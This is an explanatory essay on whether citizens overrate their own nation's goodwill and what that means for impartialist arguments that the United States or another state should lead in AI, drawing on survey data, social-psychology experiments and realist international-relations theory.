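# Do nations overrate their own goodwill? The evidence, and what it means for the case for a national AI lead

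## The impartial case for a national AI lead and the judgment it rests on

Governments and companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Many citizens of those countries want their own side to win for reasons such as security, jobs and prestige. Some people argue instead that one country should lead because its lead would be best for everyone on Earth, including people in rival countries. They are usually citizens of that country or of one of its close allies.

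A Canadian might believe that a stranger in Jakarta matters exactly as much as her neighbor in Toronto, compare the United States and China, and conclude that the United States should stay ahead in AI for the sake of both. Her moral outlook doesn't favor Canada or its allies, yet she reaches the same conclusion as an ordinary patriot. She may well be right. But her conclusion rests partly on an estimate of how well the United States would treat people outside it, and people may be poor judges of their own side's kindness. The problem is greater for an American who reasons the same way, because she is judging her own country.

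Governments can already decide overnight who may use the strongest AI systems. On 12 June 2026, the US government, citing national security, ordered the American AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users. Access returned on 1 July, after the government had lifted the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

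### The argument in four steps

An *impartialist case* is an argument that counts everyone's welfare equally, whatever their nationality, and concludes that a particular state should lead in AI. A *national AI lead* is a position in which one state, or firms under its control, has markedly more capable AI than any rival. With A for the state that the arguer favors and B for its main rival, the argument runs:

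1. Advanced AI may give the leading state great power over everyone, including people who are not its citizens.
2. The right way to judge the outcome is by everyone's welfare, counted equally.
3. State A would use that power better for everyone than state B would.
4. So A should lead.

Premise 1 has stronger and weaker versions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious one, the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. Each advance the leader makes will then speed up the next, so even a small head start will grow. The leader will use its better AI to improve its weapons, cyberattacks and factories until it could disarm its rivals with few resources and little risk. The doctrine's proponents call that position a "decisive strategic advantage".

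There are good reasons for the word "may" in the premise. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line, because AI develops continuously and along many dimensions, and competitors can copy it. It also points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive in three to five years if current trends hold, but adds that it "is not a given". Segal also notes that private laboratories hold much of the relevant capability, which makes it harder to say that a state has a lead at all. The definition therefore includes "firms under its control".

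Observers also disagree on how far ahead the United States is. Asia Society puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. A lead of either size could matter enormously if the dominance doctrine is right, but might be little more than a temporary commercial edge if it is wrong.

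The impartial case for a national lead can rest on a weaker premise than the dominance doctrine. It needs only that the leader could set terms for other people, for instance over who gets the best medical and military systems. But a weaker premise also weakens the argument, because the less power a lead brings, the less it matters to a stranger in Jakarta whether the leader means well.

Premise 2 is a moral claim, and it rules out patriotism as a reason. Someone who thinks a government should put its own citizens first can want a national lead without any opinion about how foreigners would fare. Polls about AI leadership do not separate such people from impartialists. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. In addition,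 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7% expected it to narrow the gap. These results are easy to reconcile if many of those who want the lead want it for Americans' benefit.

One can also object to premise 2 by denying that welfare is the only thing at stake. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises a question of legitimacy about national AI projects, because after a certain stage one country would be making large decisions that could affect all of humanity. Someone who shares this concern could agree that A would treat the world better than B and still deny that A has the right to decide for everyone.

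Premise 3 is an empirical judgment that no moral principle settles. It requires forecasting how two governments would behave with a kind of power no government has yet held, based on past conduct, present institutions and stated aims, which reasonable people read differently. The premise is also easy to overlook. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* states the argument in one line, saying that the higher one thinks the stakes of AI are, the more it matters that "the free world get it first," with "free world" standing in for all of premise 3.

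Here, an *insider* is a citizen or official of the state being judged, and an *outsider* is anyone else. The best-known essays for an American lead, such as those by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, come from people working in the United States. To an outsider, the claim that American AI would be better can look like an assumption. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by a citizen of neither country, complains that advocates of the race seem to take this claim "as an axiom", and asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each country's AGI. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG the US government, and AGI artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at most mental work.)

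Citizens of allied states are a mixed case. They are outsiders to the United States by the definition above, but they often share its news sources and its rivals. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, is a first-person account by a citizen of a US ally who had absorbed the view that American laboratories must win. The post attributes that view partly to a media environment that teaches suspicion of non-Western states. After going through the evidence, this person became "much more ambivalent". One person's report proves little about anyone else, but it does suggest that an alliance can influence the judgment of people who are formally outsiders.

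Even if premise 3 is true and A's lead would be better than B's, it follows that A should lead only if two conditions hold. One of the two must lead, and trying to lead must not do more harm than good. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, deny the second condition. They argue that a race could end with the rival ahead, with a war, or with nobody in control of the AI. Someone persuaded by them can fully accept premise 3 and still oppose the race.

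### What goodwill is, and what people confuse with it

The *benevolence* of a state, or its *goodwill*, is the weight that its conduct gives to the interests of people who are not its citizens. One way to make "weight" precise is to imagine a government that chooses its policies as though to maximize

(welfare of its citizens) + *w* × (welfare of everyone else).

A government with *w* = 1 would be perfectly impartial. One with *w* = 0 would ignore foreigners except where they were useful or dangerous, and one with a negative *w* would accept some loss to hurt them. No real government computes such a sum, and one may treat allies with a high *w* and enemies with a low one, but the formula helps clarify what a claim of goodwill means. If *w* is close to zero for both the United States and China, and each serves its own citizens equally well, someone who counts all people equally should prefer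 China, because it has about four times as many citizens. An impartialist who favors the United States therefore needs a real difference in goodwill, or some other advantage large enough to outweigh the difference in population.

Rendall and colleagues write that states and leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests, not those of humanity. If they are right, *w* may be low everywhere, and any difference between A and B may be small.

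Another possible advantage is competence. A government that cared a great deal about outsiders could still lose control of a dangerous system, and its goodwill would then help nobody. A commenter replying to the 2025 LessWrong post argued that we should first ask whether a country's laboratories are likely to build a superintelligence that obeys its leaders, and only then ask what those leaders would do with it. The commenter thought the United States did better on the first question because far more people there work on the problem, but conceded that it too "leaves a lot to be desired". This argument for premise 3 does not depend on American goodwill.

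People can mistake good government at home for goodwill toward other countries. Free elections, courts and a free press mostly protect citizens, and a state can treat its own people well and foreigners badly. One commenter on the June 2026 post said that authoritarianism is mostly a domestic question, and *About the US vs. China argument*, also on LessWrong, argued that foreign policy is the more relevant comparison. It described China as broadly less interventionist and argued that people living far from both countries were more likely to be bombed by the United States than by China.

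A state's elections and courts can reasonably be treated as evidence of how it would treat foreigners if it took the lead. In a future where the leading state has far more power than today, these domestic checks might be the only thing protecting anyone, including foreigners, from an ambitious leader. The evidence is indirect, since foreigners do not vote in those elections and usually cannot sue in those courts. Present-day foreign policy is more direct evidence, but it comes from a world in which other states can still push back.

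Good intentions can also lead to harm. The same writer grants that American military action has often had noble aims, such as stopping genocide, but calls this "cold comfort" to people whose families it has killed. The definition of benevolence likewise judges a state mainly by what it does. Officials' sincerity does not make their state benevolent in this sense if they do harm through ignorance or wishful thinking. This matters for people judging their own state, because they hear a lot about their government's intentions and often little about how its policies turned out abroad.

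### Three claims about bias

A *national self-serving bias* is a systematic tendency to judge one's own state more favorably than the evidence warrants. A favorable judgment alone doesn't show this bias, because some state must be the most benevolent, or at least tied for it, and its citizens are correct if they say so. But a correct judgment can still be biased if the person would have reached it, or something close to it, whatever the evidence had been. For example, a football fan who predicts every season that the home team will win the league will be right in the year it does, but even that year the prediction gives no information about the team's chances.

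People who worry about the impartialist case often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

People **favor** their own country when they rate it more highly than they rate others, or more highly than others rate it. Ordinary surveys can show this. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries and found that more people trust their own country to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. The median share who trusted their own country was 55%, according to IT-Online. There were exceptions, such as Greece, where only 22% did. Everyone could also be right, since all 25 countries could regulate AI well.

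People **overrate** their country's goodwill when they judge it to be greater than it is. Ratings alone cannot establish this, because they have to be compared with some standard. The standard might be a record of conduct, such as aid given or civilians killed. It might also be an experiment in which researchers describe the same act but change the name of the country that did it, or in which people judge without knowing which country is theirs. Disagreement between insiders and outsiders is weaker evidence, because it shows only that at least one group is wrong or knows less, and outsiders have their own grudges and loyalties.

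If the citizens of twenty states each believe that their own state treats foreigners best, then at least nineteen of those beliefs are false, barring ties. That would be strong evidence of a general bias, but it would not show which state's citizens, if any, are right. Every advocate of a national lead can therefore hope that their own state is the exception.

**Decisive overrating.** The error is large enough to change a comparison between two states. This is the claim that would damage premise 3, and it is the hardest to establish, since it requires the size of the error as well as its direction. Let *a* and *b* be the true goodwill of A and B on some common scale, and let *e* and *f* be an insider's errors about each, positive for overrating. The insider then perceives a difference of

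(*a* + *e*) − (*b* + *f*) = (*a* − *b*) + (*e* − *f*).

People wrongly rank A above B only if B is in fact more benevolent and *e* − *f* is greater than *b* − *a*. Someone who overrates both states by the same amount still ranks them correctly. A person who judges their own country accurately can still get the order wrong by underrating the rival, so a study that measures only how much people overrate their own country may miss one of the two sources of error.

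Polling on trust in AI regulation shows how this can happen. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 13% trusted China, a difference of 31 points. The medians across all 25 countries were 37% and 27%, a difference of 10 points. The question was about effective regulation, which is closer to competence than to goodwill, and the 25-country medians don't measure the truth. But if they did, Americans would be exaggerating their country's advantage threefold, mostly by rating China lower than others do, and would still be right to rank the United States higher.

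The true difference in goodwill may be small, though. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) reports on interviews in three dozen countries between February and May 2026. In many of them, general opinion of China had become more favorable than general opinion of the U.S. General opinion is again only a rough measure of goodwill, and it can shift with a change of president. If the true difference were near zero, or slightly in China's favor, a 21-point exaggeration would be enough to decide which state an American thought should lead.

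## Why people might overrate their own country's goodwill

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people might think too well of their own country. In some explanations, people believe their country is kind partly because they want it to be. Others involve incomplete information, which would mislead even someone with no such wish. The difference matters for correcting the bias, because wider reading can supply missing facts but may do little to counter wishful thinking.

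### Pride in the group

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, starts from the idea that people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups. An Australian may feel proud when another Australian wins a gold medal, though she did nothing to earn it. She therefore has a reason to want Australia to compare well with other countries. Golec de Zavala and Keenan call this goal "positive ingroup distinctiveness", a favorable evaluation of one's own group relative to others.

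*Moral Tribalism* (Bocian, Cichocka and Wojciszke, 2020) reviews research finding that people care more about belonging to a moral group than to a competent or sociable one. If that holds for nations, an unflattering moral comparison lowers a citizen's self-esteem, and she will look for a better one. She may be able to find it without believing anything false. A citizen of a large country can count foreign aid in dollars, a citizen of a small and generous one can count it as a share of national income, and both can truthfully say that their country does well.

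The same motive can also make people harsher on their own side. Members of a group sometimes condemn a misbehaving member more severely than an outsider who does the same thing, because the member threatens the group's good name. Psychologists call this the "black sheep effect." A citizen ashamed of her country's war may judge it more severely than most foreigners do. So social identity theory gives a reason to expect bias, but doesn't always predict its direction.

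### Collective narcissism and secure attachment

*Collective narcissism* is a belief in the greatness of one's group, combined with a demand that others recognize it. Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and colleagues introduced the modern concept in *Collective narcissism and its social consequences* (2009). The questionnaire that measures it adapts items from tests of individual narcissism, replacing the self with the group. People can base their belief in the group's greatness on almost anything, including military might, God's love, exceptional suffering, benevolence and tolerance (Golec de Zavala, Dyduch-Hazar and Lantos, *Collective Narcissism*, 2019). Someone can therefore be narcissistic about her country's kindness, believing that it is uniquely generous and resenting foreigners who don't say so.

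Other people feel pride in their country and close ties to their compatriots without needing others to recognize its worth. Psychologists call this secure attachment, often measured as "in-group satisfaction". It often occurs together with collective narcissism, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.63 according to *Collective Narcissism and In-Group Satisfaction Are Associated With Different Emotional Profiles*. When researchers control for this overlap, however, collective narcissism is associated with seeing other groups as hostile, and in-group satisfaction with seeing them as trustworthy and benevolent. A collective narcissist is therefore likely to overrate her own country and underrate its rival, while a securely attached person may overrate both and still rank them correctly.

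Bocian and colleagues tested whether the distinction affects moral judgment. They wrote a fake news story in which a pub owner throws out foreign customers after a quarrel and a local prosecutor drops the case against him. Some participants read that their own country's prosecutor had done this to foreigners, and others that a foreign prosecutor had done it to their compatriots. Neither the first experiment, with 185 Polish and British participants, nor the second, with 404 British ones, found any average preference for the home prosecutor. In the second, people high in national narcissism rated the home prosecutor's conduct about a third of a point more moral on a five-point scale. People low in it did the reverse, by about four tenths of a point. (High and low here mean one standard deviation above and below the average.)

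Ordinary identification with the nation did not explain the bias in the first experiment. It seemed to in the second, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for narcissism. Participants filled in the narcissism questionnaire after reading the story, which could have affected their answers, and the story was about a pub quarrel, so the results may not apply to foreign policy. In a later experiment, the same team asked 711 Americans about a foreign policy decision, President Trump's choice to stand by Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. National narcissism predicted seeing the decision as moral, especially strongly when the researchers had drawn attention to the American interests at stake.

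People may also overrate their country's goodwill because they give little weight to harm done to foreigners, which makes it easy to think that their own country has done them little harm. *We're All the Same* reports a French study in which people high in national narcissism judged Russia's attack on Ukraine less harshly than a possible attack on France, while people low in it judged the two alike.

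Collective narcissism alone would do little to weaken the impartialist case for a national AI lead, because someone who argues from the welfare of all humanity probably doesn't think that her nation deserves special treatment. The causes below could still lead her to overrate its goodwill.

### Reasoning toward a welcome conclusion

*Motivated reasoning* means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. People who do this apply a lower standard to evidence they like, but it rarely feels like wishful thinking because they are still looking at evidence. An American who reads that a Russian missile hit a hospital may accept the report at once. If the missile is American, she may ask who counted the dead, whether soldiers were hiding inside and what the pilot knew. These are good questions, but asking them only about the American missile is biased.

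People tend to judge questionable acts as less wrong when they benefit from them. *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists* (Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports six preregistered studies with 1,680 participants, in which this bias persisted regardless of how much mental capacity participants had available. This suggests that thinking harder does not remove the bias. People also tend to see those they like as more moral, according to the review *Egocentric biases in moral judgments of character and behavior*. Applying these findings to nations requires assuming that citizens treat their country somewhat as they treat themselves or a friend.

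The political scientist Richard Herrmann proposed a theory specifically about nations in *How Attachments to the Nation Shape Beliefs About the World* (2017). In his account, attachment gives a person an emotional stake in world events. When something helps or threatens the nation, she feels pleasure, fear or anger in proportion to her attachment, and she then tends to adopt beliefs that fit the feeling, which can include beliefs about other countries' intentions. A strongly attached American who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI may feel threatened and so come to think worse of China's motives, although the breakthrough gives little information about them. Someone with no attachment to either country would not change her estimate of Chinese goodwill on hearing the same news.

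Unlike social identity theory, this account applies even when the citizen's self-esteem isn't at stake. It also implies that the bias should vary with events and be worst during a crisis or a race.

### Why people miss their own bias

The *bias blind spot* is the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. In a study described in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004), Stanford undergraduates read short descriptions of eight well-known biases and rated how prone they and the average American were to each. They rated themselves less prone to all eight. Travelers at San Francisco's airport did the same when comparing themselves with other travelers there.

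Pronin, Gilovich and Ross trace the blind spot partly to vanity and partly to people's assumption that they see the world as it is. People therefore expect any reasonable, informed person to agree with them, and they explain disagreement by something wrong with the other person. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers asked people to choose among five positions on American policy toward Afghanistan. Respondents attributed their own position to things like logic and knowledge of the region. They attributed the position they liked least much more to things like wishful thinking and ideological rigidity.

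The second source is introspection. A person who wonders whether she is biased searches her own mind and finds reasons for her views but no sign of bias, since she can't notice most biases. She trusts other people less when they say they have searched their own minds. In another study, Arab and Jewish students each said that belonging to their own group gave people more insight into the Middle East conflict, and less bias, than belonging to the other group did.

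The blind spot can affect an American who hears a Brazilian call American goodwill a myth. She may put the remark down to old grievances, check her own view, find sound arguments for it and become more confident. A Brazilian who is certain that Americans are deluded can make the same mistake, so the blind spot doesn't support either side. It makes people less likely to correct an inflated view of their country, but it doesn't cause that view.

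One experiment that Pronin, Gilovich and Ross recount suggests how the blind spot might affect comparisons between states. Students predicted how they and their peers would act when being generous meant giving something up, such as whether they would buy flowers for a campus charity. They expected self-interest to influence their peers a good deal and themselves hardly at all. Their predictions about their peers were roughly right, but they overestimated their own generosity. By analogy, a citizen's cynicism about a rival government might be accurate, but she might be wrong not to apply it to her own.

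In three experiments with 473 participants, *Missing a beam in thine own eye* (Bąba, Cichocka and Cisłak-Wójcik) found that people expected the most hostility toward outsiders from those high in national narcissism. Participants who were high in it themselves were less likely to expect this, which suggests they have a blind spot.

### One-sided information

A fair-minded person can still overrate her country's goodwill if she sees a skewed sample of the facts. Schools usually teach history from the nation's point of view. An American pupil is likely to hear about the Marshall Plan, which helped to rebuild Europe after 1945, well before she hears about the coup that the United States backed in Iran in 1953. Governments publicize their aid and classify their covert operations. News coverage can also be skewed. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and an American warship shot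 down an Iranian one in 1988. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1991) found that American media mostly treated the first as a moral outrage and the second as a technical failure. There were real differences between the two cases, but a reader who relied on this coverage would have learned much more about Soviet guilt than about American guilt.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that two countries each do 50 kind and 50 harmful things abroad. Citizens of the first hear about 80% of their own country's kind acts and 40% of its harmful ones, and for the rival these figures are reversed. They will know of 40 kind and 20 harmful acts by their own country, and of 20 kind and 40 harmful acts by the rival. If they take the sample at face value, they will conclude that two thirds of their country's acts were kind, against one third of the rival's. The true difference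 is zero. More generally, if *p* is the share of kind acts that people hear about and *q* the share of harmful ones, then

perceived odds of kindness = true odds × (*p* / *q*).

Someone who knew *p* and *q* could correct for them, but people can't easily count the acts that they have never heard of.

A free press should reduce this bias, and can even reverse it. American journalists exposed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and people in a democracy may hear more about their own government's failures than about other governments'. People in China have much less access to criticism of their government. Selective information could therefore bias Americans and Chinese people to quite different degrees.

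People may also understand their own side's intentions better. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe a 1972 argument by the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett that a person knows her own intentions directly, while an observer has to infer them and often gets them wrong. A citizen knows her government's intentions less directly than her own, but she speaks its language, follows its debates and perhaps knows people who work for it. She therefore has some real advantage over outsiders in judging its motives, though less in judging its results.

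Jones and Nisbett also argued that people who act attend to the situation they face, while observers attend to the person acting. If the same is true of how citizens see states, they would explain their own country's air strikes by the threat it faced and a rival's air strikes by the rival's aggressive character. The strikes would then lower their opinion of the rival's goodwill but not of their own country's, even if they had no wish to favor their own country.

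### Carr, Niebuhr and Morgenthau on powerful states

Scholars of international relations described something like this bias decades before psychologists measured it. Three of them, all associated with the "realist" school, which explains world politics largely by power, thought states sincerely confuse their own interest with everyone's.

The British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr thought dominant groups tend to confuse their own interests with everyone's. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he discussed the charge that English speakers were unusually skilled hypocrites who disguised national selfishness as the common good, and offered a simpler explanation. Moral theories, he argued, come from "a dominant group which identifies itself with the community as a whole" and has the means to spread its outlook. Britain prospered from peace and free trade, so its thinkers found it obvious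 that these served all nations, while countries that wanted to change the existing order saw a doctrine that suited the winners. Carr conceded that a dominant power's claim to serve the common good could be partly true, since its collapse might harm everyone else. An advocate of an American AI lead could use that concession, but a Chinese advocate could use it equally well if China were ahead.

In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that "patriotism transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism." Devotion to a nation is generous compared with selfishness or loyalty to a clan, and a citizen may give up money or even her life for it. Because her sacrifice is real, she easily assumes that the nation's cause is unselfish too, and she stops examining what the nation does with her devotion. If Niebuhr was right, being generous does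 little to keep people from overrating their own country.

In *Politics Among Nations*, first published in 1948, the German-born American political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that all nations are tempted to clothe their aims "in the moral purposes of the universe". He warned that a state that gives in to this temptation loses its sense of proportion and may destroy others in the name of a principle. His remedy was to think of every state, including one's own, as pursuing interests defined in terms of power. People could then judge other nations as they judge their own, and respect other nations' interests while protecting their own.

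All three argued from history and selected examples, mostly the words of statesmen and writers. This evidence can't show how common the confusion is, and a leader who invokes humanity may be spreading propaganda he doesn't believe. Their distinctive contribution to the question of bias is Carr's argument that the confusion is linked to power. If he is right, citizens of the strongest states would be the most likely to mistake their country's interest for the world's.

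### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about who is biased and what would help.

| Explanation | Does bias grow with attachment? | Does hiding the country's name remove it? | Do facts correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride in the group | Yes, with any strong identification | Yes | Partly, since people can switch to a more flattering comparison |
| Collective narcissism | With narcissism, but not with secure attachment | Yes | Hardly, and criticism may provoke hostility |
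| Herrmann's emotional reasoning | Yes, most of all in a crisis | Yes | Partly, and least among the strongly attached |
| One-sided information | No, among people with the same sources | Only if the description is balanced | Yes |
| Better knowledge of one's own side's intentions | Not in itself | Yes, if both sides' reasons appear | Yes, if they cover the rival's reasons |

People may judge an act more kindly when their own country did it because they want to think well of that country, or because of what they already believe about it, and these tests don't easily separate the two. A reader who knows one state's long record of peacekeeping and another's of annexing its neighbors can reasonably interpret the same troop movement differently depending on which state made it. So an experiment that hides the country's name can show that the name influences people without showing why. The effect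 of attachment is also hard to isolate, because patriotic people may choose patriotic news, and a bias that comes from the news would then seem to come from their feelings.

A sharper test is to show citizens and foreigners the same full record of a country's conduct. If one-sided information is the whole cause of the overrating, both groups should move toward the same estimate of the country's goodwill, provided they trust the record. If people also overrate their country because they want it to be good, the most attached citizens should change their estimates least. Because people tend to notice bias more readily in others than in themselves (the bias blind spot), many citizens who are told that people overrate their own country should agree that their compatriots do, but leave their own estimate unchanged.

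## Experiments in which the same act is attributed to different countries

People apply a *double standard* when they give the same act a different moral rating depending on which country did it. Psychologists can test for this by describing an act, such as a country sending troops to help a friendly government put down a revolt, and changing only the country's name. If Americans rate the American intervention as more moral than the Russian one, the difference must come from something they connect with the name, because the descriptions are otherwise identical.

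An American who tells a pollster that her country behaves better abroad than Russia may be reacting to real differences in what the two countries have done, so an ordinary survey can't show whether she is biased. The experiments describe the same act and change only the country said to have done it. Participants still remember what each country has done, though, and most of the dispute over what these experiments prove is about how those memories affect their answers.

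Some researchers show every participant both versions. Participants may then notice the pairing and try to be consistent, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Other researchers show each participant one version, chosen at random, so participants have little chance of guessing what the experiment is about.

### American and Soviet acts

The psychologist Stuart Oskamp set the pattern for these experiments in a 1965 study. He asked American university students about similar or identical acts by the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that they applied a double standard.

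*A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes* (Oskamp and Hartry, 1968) repeated the exercise with 320 college freshmen and 50 acts that both countries had recently carried out. The students almost always approved of the American act and usually disapproved of the identical Soviet one. The gap was widest for warlike and competitive acts, fairly small for conciliatory ones, and almost absent for acts that involved the free spread of information. An American who compares how the United States and China would use a commanding lead in AI is thinking largely about coercion and competition, where her double standard is likely to be widest if the 1968 pattern still holds.

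Oskamp and Hartry also found that presenting both sides made ratings more neutral, mainly by lowering the students' opinion of American warlike acts. This fits the explanation that people overrate their country because they have heard only one side. But more neutral ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. If Soviet conduct really was worse, a student who moved toward the middle may have moved away from the truth.

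All of these students were judging their own country, so the results can't separate national pride from beliefs about the Soviet Union that any Westerner might have held. Eagles and Tobin addressed this in *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) by giving parallel questionnaires to American and French-Canadian students, using those of Oskamp's statements that still applied and some newer ones. Both groups showed a double standard in favor of the United States, and it was stronger among the Americans. The students' gender, education and party made little difference.

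The Canadians' double standard suggests that pride in one's own country isn't the only cause, and the Americans' larger one suggests that facts known to everybody aren't either. The extra gap among Americans is the best candidate for a national self-serving bias. The gap that the Canadians shared could reflect a real difference between the superpowers, or what people in an allied country read and hear. The result is mildly reassuring for a Canadian who favors an American AI lead, because she is probably less biased toward the United States than an American is, though she isn't a neutral judge.

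### Torture by one's own services

In *Social identity and perceptions of torture*, Tarrant, Branscombe and colleagues (2012) ran two studies that did not involve Cold War rivalry. British and American participants read a media report about the torture of a terrorist suspect. Some believed that their own nation's security services had done it, and others that another nation's had. The first group judged the torture more morally justified.

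Tarrant and colleagues also examined why people judged torture by their own side more leniently. In one study, people felt less empathy for the victim when their own services had tortured him, which helped to account for the more lenient judgment. In the other, people blamed the victim more. Nyla Branscombe, a co-author, told NPR (2014) that when their own group's identity is at stake, people also change their criteria for how severe a harm is, so that an act may stop counting as torture at all. This shift is hard to notice in oneself, because someone can sincerely oppose all torture and still excuse her government by no longer counting what it did as torture.

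Bocian and colleagues found no average preference for the home country's official in their experiments with the pub owner and the prosecutor, so the double standard doesn't appear in every story about one's own nation. Torture of a terrorist suspect touches national security and national shame more than a pub quarrel does, which may explain the difference, but the two sets of studies used different scenarios and questions, so they can't settle it.

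### Why the other side fights

Goodwill is partly a matter of motives, and people can disagree about motives even when they agree about what happened. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports studies that asked people on both sides of a conflict why each side fights. In the first, 285 American Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was motivated more by love of its members than by hatred of its opponents, and the other party more by hatred than by love.

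The team then surveyed representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Interviewers reminded the Israelis that Palestinians had fired rockets into Israel and that Israelis had bombed Gaza, and that many people on each side supported their own side's attacks. They then asked whether that support came from love of one's own side, and whether it came from hatred of the other. The Palestinians answered the same questions. Answers ran from 1 ("certainly no") to 4 ("certainly yes"), with these averages:

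| Who judged whom | Love of own side | Hatred of other side |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis about Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis about Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians about Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians about Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Both groups thought the other side acted more from hatred than from love, and that their own side did not. The effect was large, accounting for half of the variation in the Israelis' ratings and about a quarter in the Palestinians', once the analysis set aside other sources of variation. The Palestinians drew the contrast less sharply because they described their own side as moved by hatred almost as much as by love. Waytz and colleagues suggest that open anger may be more acceptable in a group with less power.

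The table also shows where the two sides disagreed. They rated Palestinian hatred nearly the same (3.27 from Israelis, 3.29 from Palestinians), but Israelis rated Palestinian love more than a point lower than Palestinians did. Their ratings of Israeli love were within a third of a point of each other, but Palestinians rated Israeli hatred more than a point higher than Israelis did. People's reports of their own side's motives can't be taken as the truth either, and the rockets and the bombing were different acts. Waytz and colleagues say they use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not an error.

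Only the hatred column bears directly on benevolence, because a government could love its own citizens and ignore everyone else. Someone who wrongly attributes hatred to a rival will underrate its goodwill.

In a further study, Waytz and colleagues tried to shrink the effect with money. They asked 331 American partisans to rate both parties' motives and told half of them they could earn a $12 bonus for rating the opposing party accurately. Without the offer, ratings of the other party averaged 5.27 for hatred and 3.89 for love on a seven-point scale. With the offer, they averaged 4.35 for hatred and 4.70 for love, reversing the usual tendency to see more hatred than love in the other side.

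People may hold a fairer view than the one they first give, and produce it if they have a reason to think. But the participants may only have been guessing how their opponents describe themselves, since the researchers had told them that winning the payment depended on matching the opposing party's answers. A Democrat could guess well while still believing that Republicans deceive themselves about their motives. Waytz and colleagues also did not test the payment on Israelis or Palestinians, and they caution that it might work differently in a violent conflict.

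Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the asymmetry, and ran two follow-up studies of American partisans. People who felt more threatened by the other party rated its motives more negatively, but rated their own party's motives no differently. These results are correlational and concern parties rather than nations. If the same holds between states, an AI race that makes citizens feel threatened would mostly distort their view of the rival, as Herrmann's theory of attachment and emotion would also suggest.

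### Judging aggression in the United States and Russia

Pomeroy and Rathbun (2024), in *Just business*, give another reason to expect people to think badly of a rival. They tested whether ordinary people see conflict between states as international relations scholars often do, as a clash of interests without moral feeling. In their first experiment, American respondents read about a fictional state that was developing nuclear weapons. Respondents saw the state as more threatening and less moral when it had more offensive capability, a worse history or interests further from America's. The moral judgment helped to explain the sense of threat.

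A worse history is a fair reason to think less of a state's morals. Capability and differing interests are much weaker reasons, since a kind government can be strong and want different things. Herrmann's theory predicts a similar reaction when citizens strongly attached to their country hear of a rival's AI breakthrough.

In two further experiments, Americans and Russians read about aggression against a third country. The aggressor wanted either water that its population needed or oil that would help its economy. Respondents in both countries condemned the aggression in both cases, which weakens the idea that one of the two publics lacks a moral standard against attacking other countries. The experiments don't measure a double standard, because they varied the aggressor's motive and not whether the aggressor was the respondent's own country.

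### Results that count against a general bias

In some experiments, people judged acts by their own group, or by their country's friends, no more gently than the same acts by others. In *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments that asked 2,776 participants which of 25 controversial forms of protest, such as blocking a road, were acceptable. The researchers varied who was protesting and for what, and found no consistent sign that people were more tolerant of protesters who shared their class, race or gender.

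The cause mattered more than the group. Progressive participants accepted more kinds of protest for workers' rights, for defunding the police and against restrictions on abortion than for causes they opposed. Conservatives tolerated protests for abortion restrictions somewhat more than protests against them, but rejected protests for and against defunding the police equally.

Class, race and gender may not work like nationality, since a citizen has a government that acts in her name and a national press that reports on it. But the finding suggests that some national double standards may reflect a bias toward a cause rather than a country. An American may excuse American acts because she thinks the United States stands for democracy, and might excuse the same acts by any other country she saw that way. This bias could mislead her about foreign policy just as badly, and it is the one she should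 worry about if she supports an American AI lead because she wants "the free world" to win.

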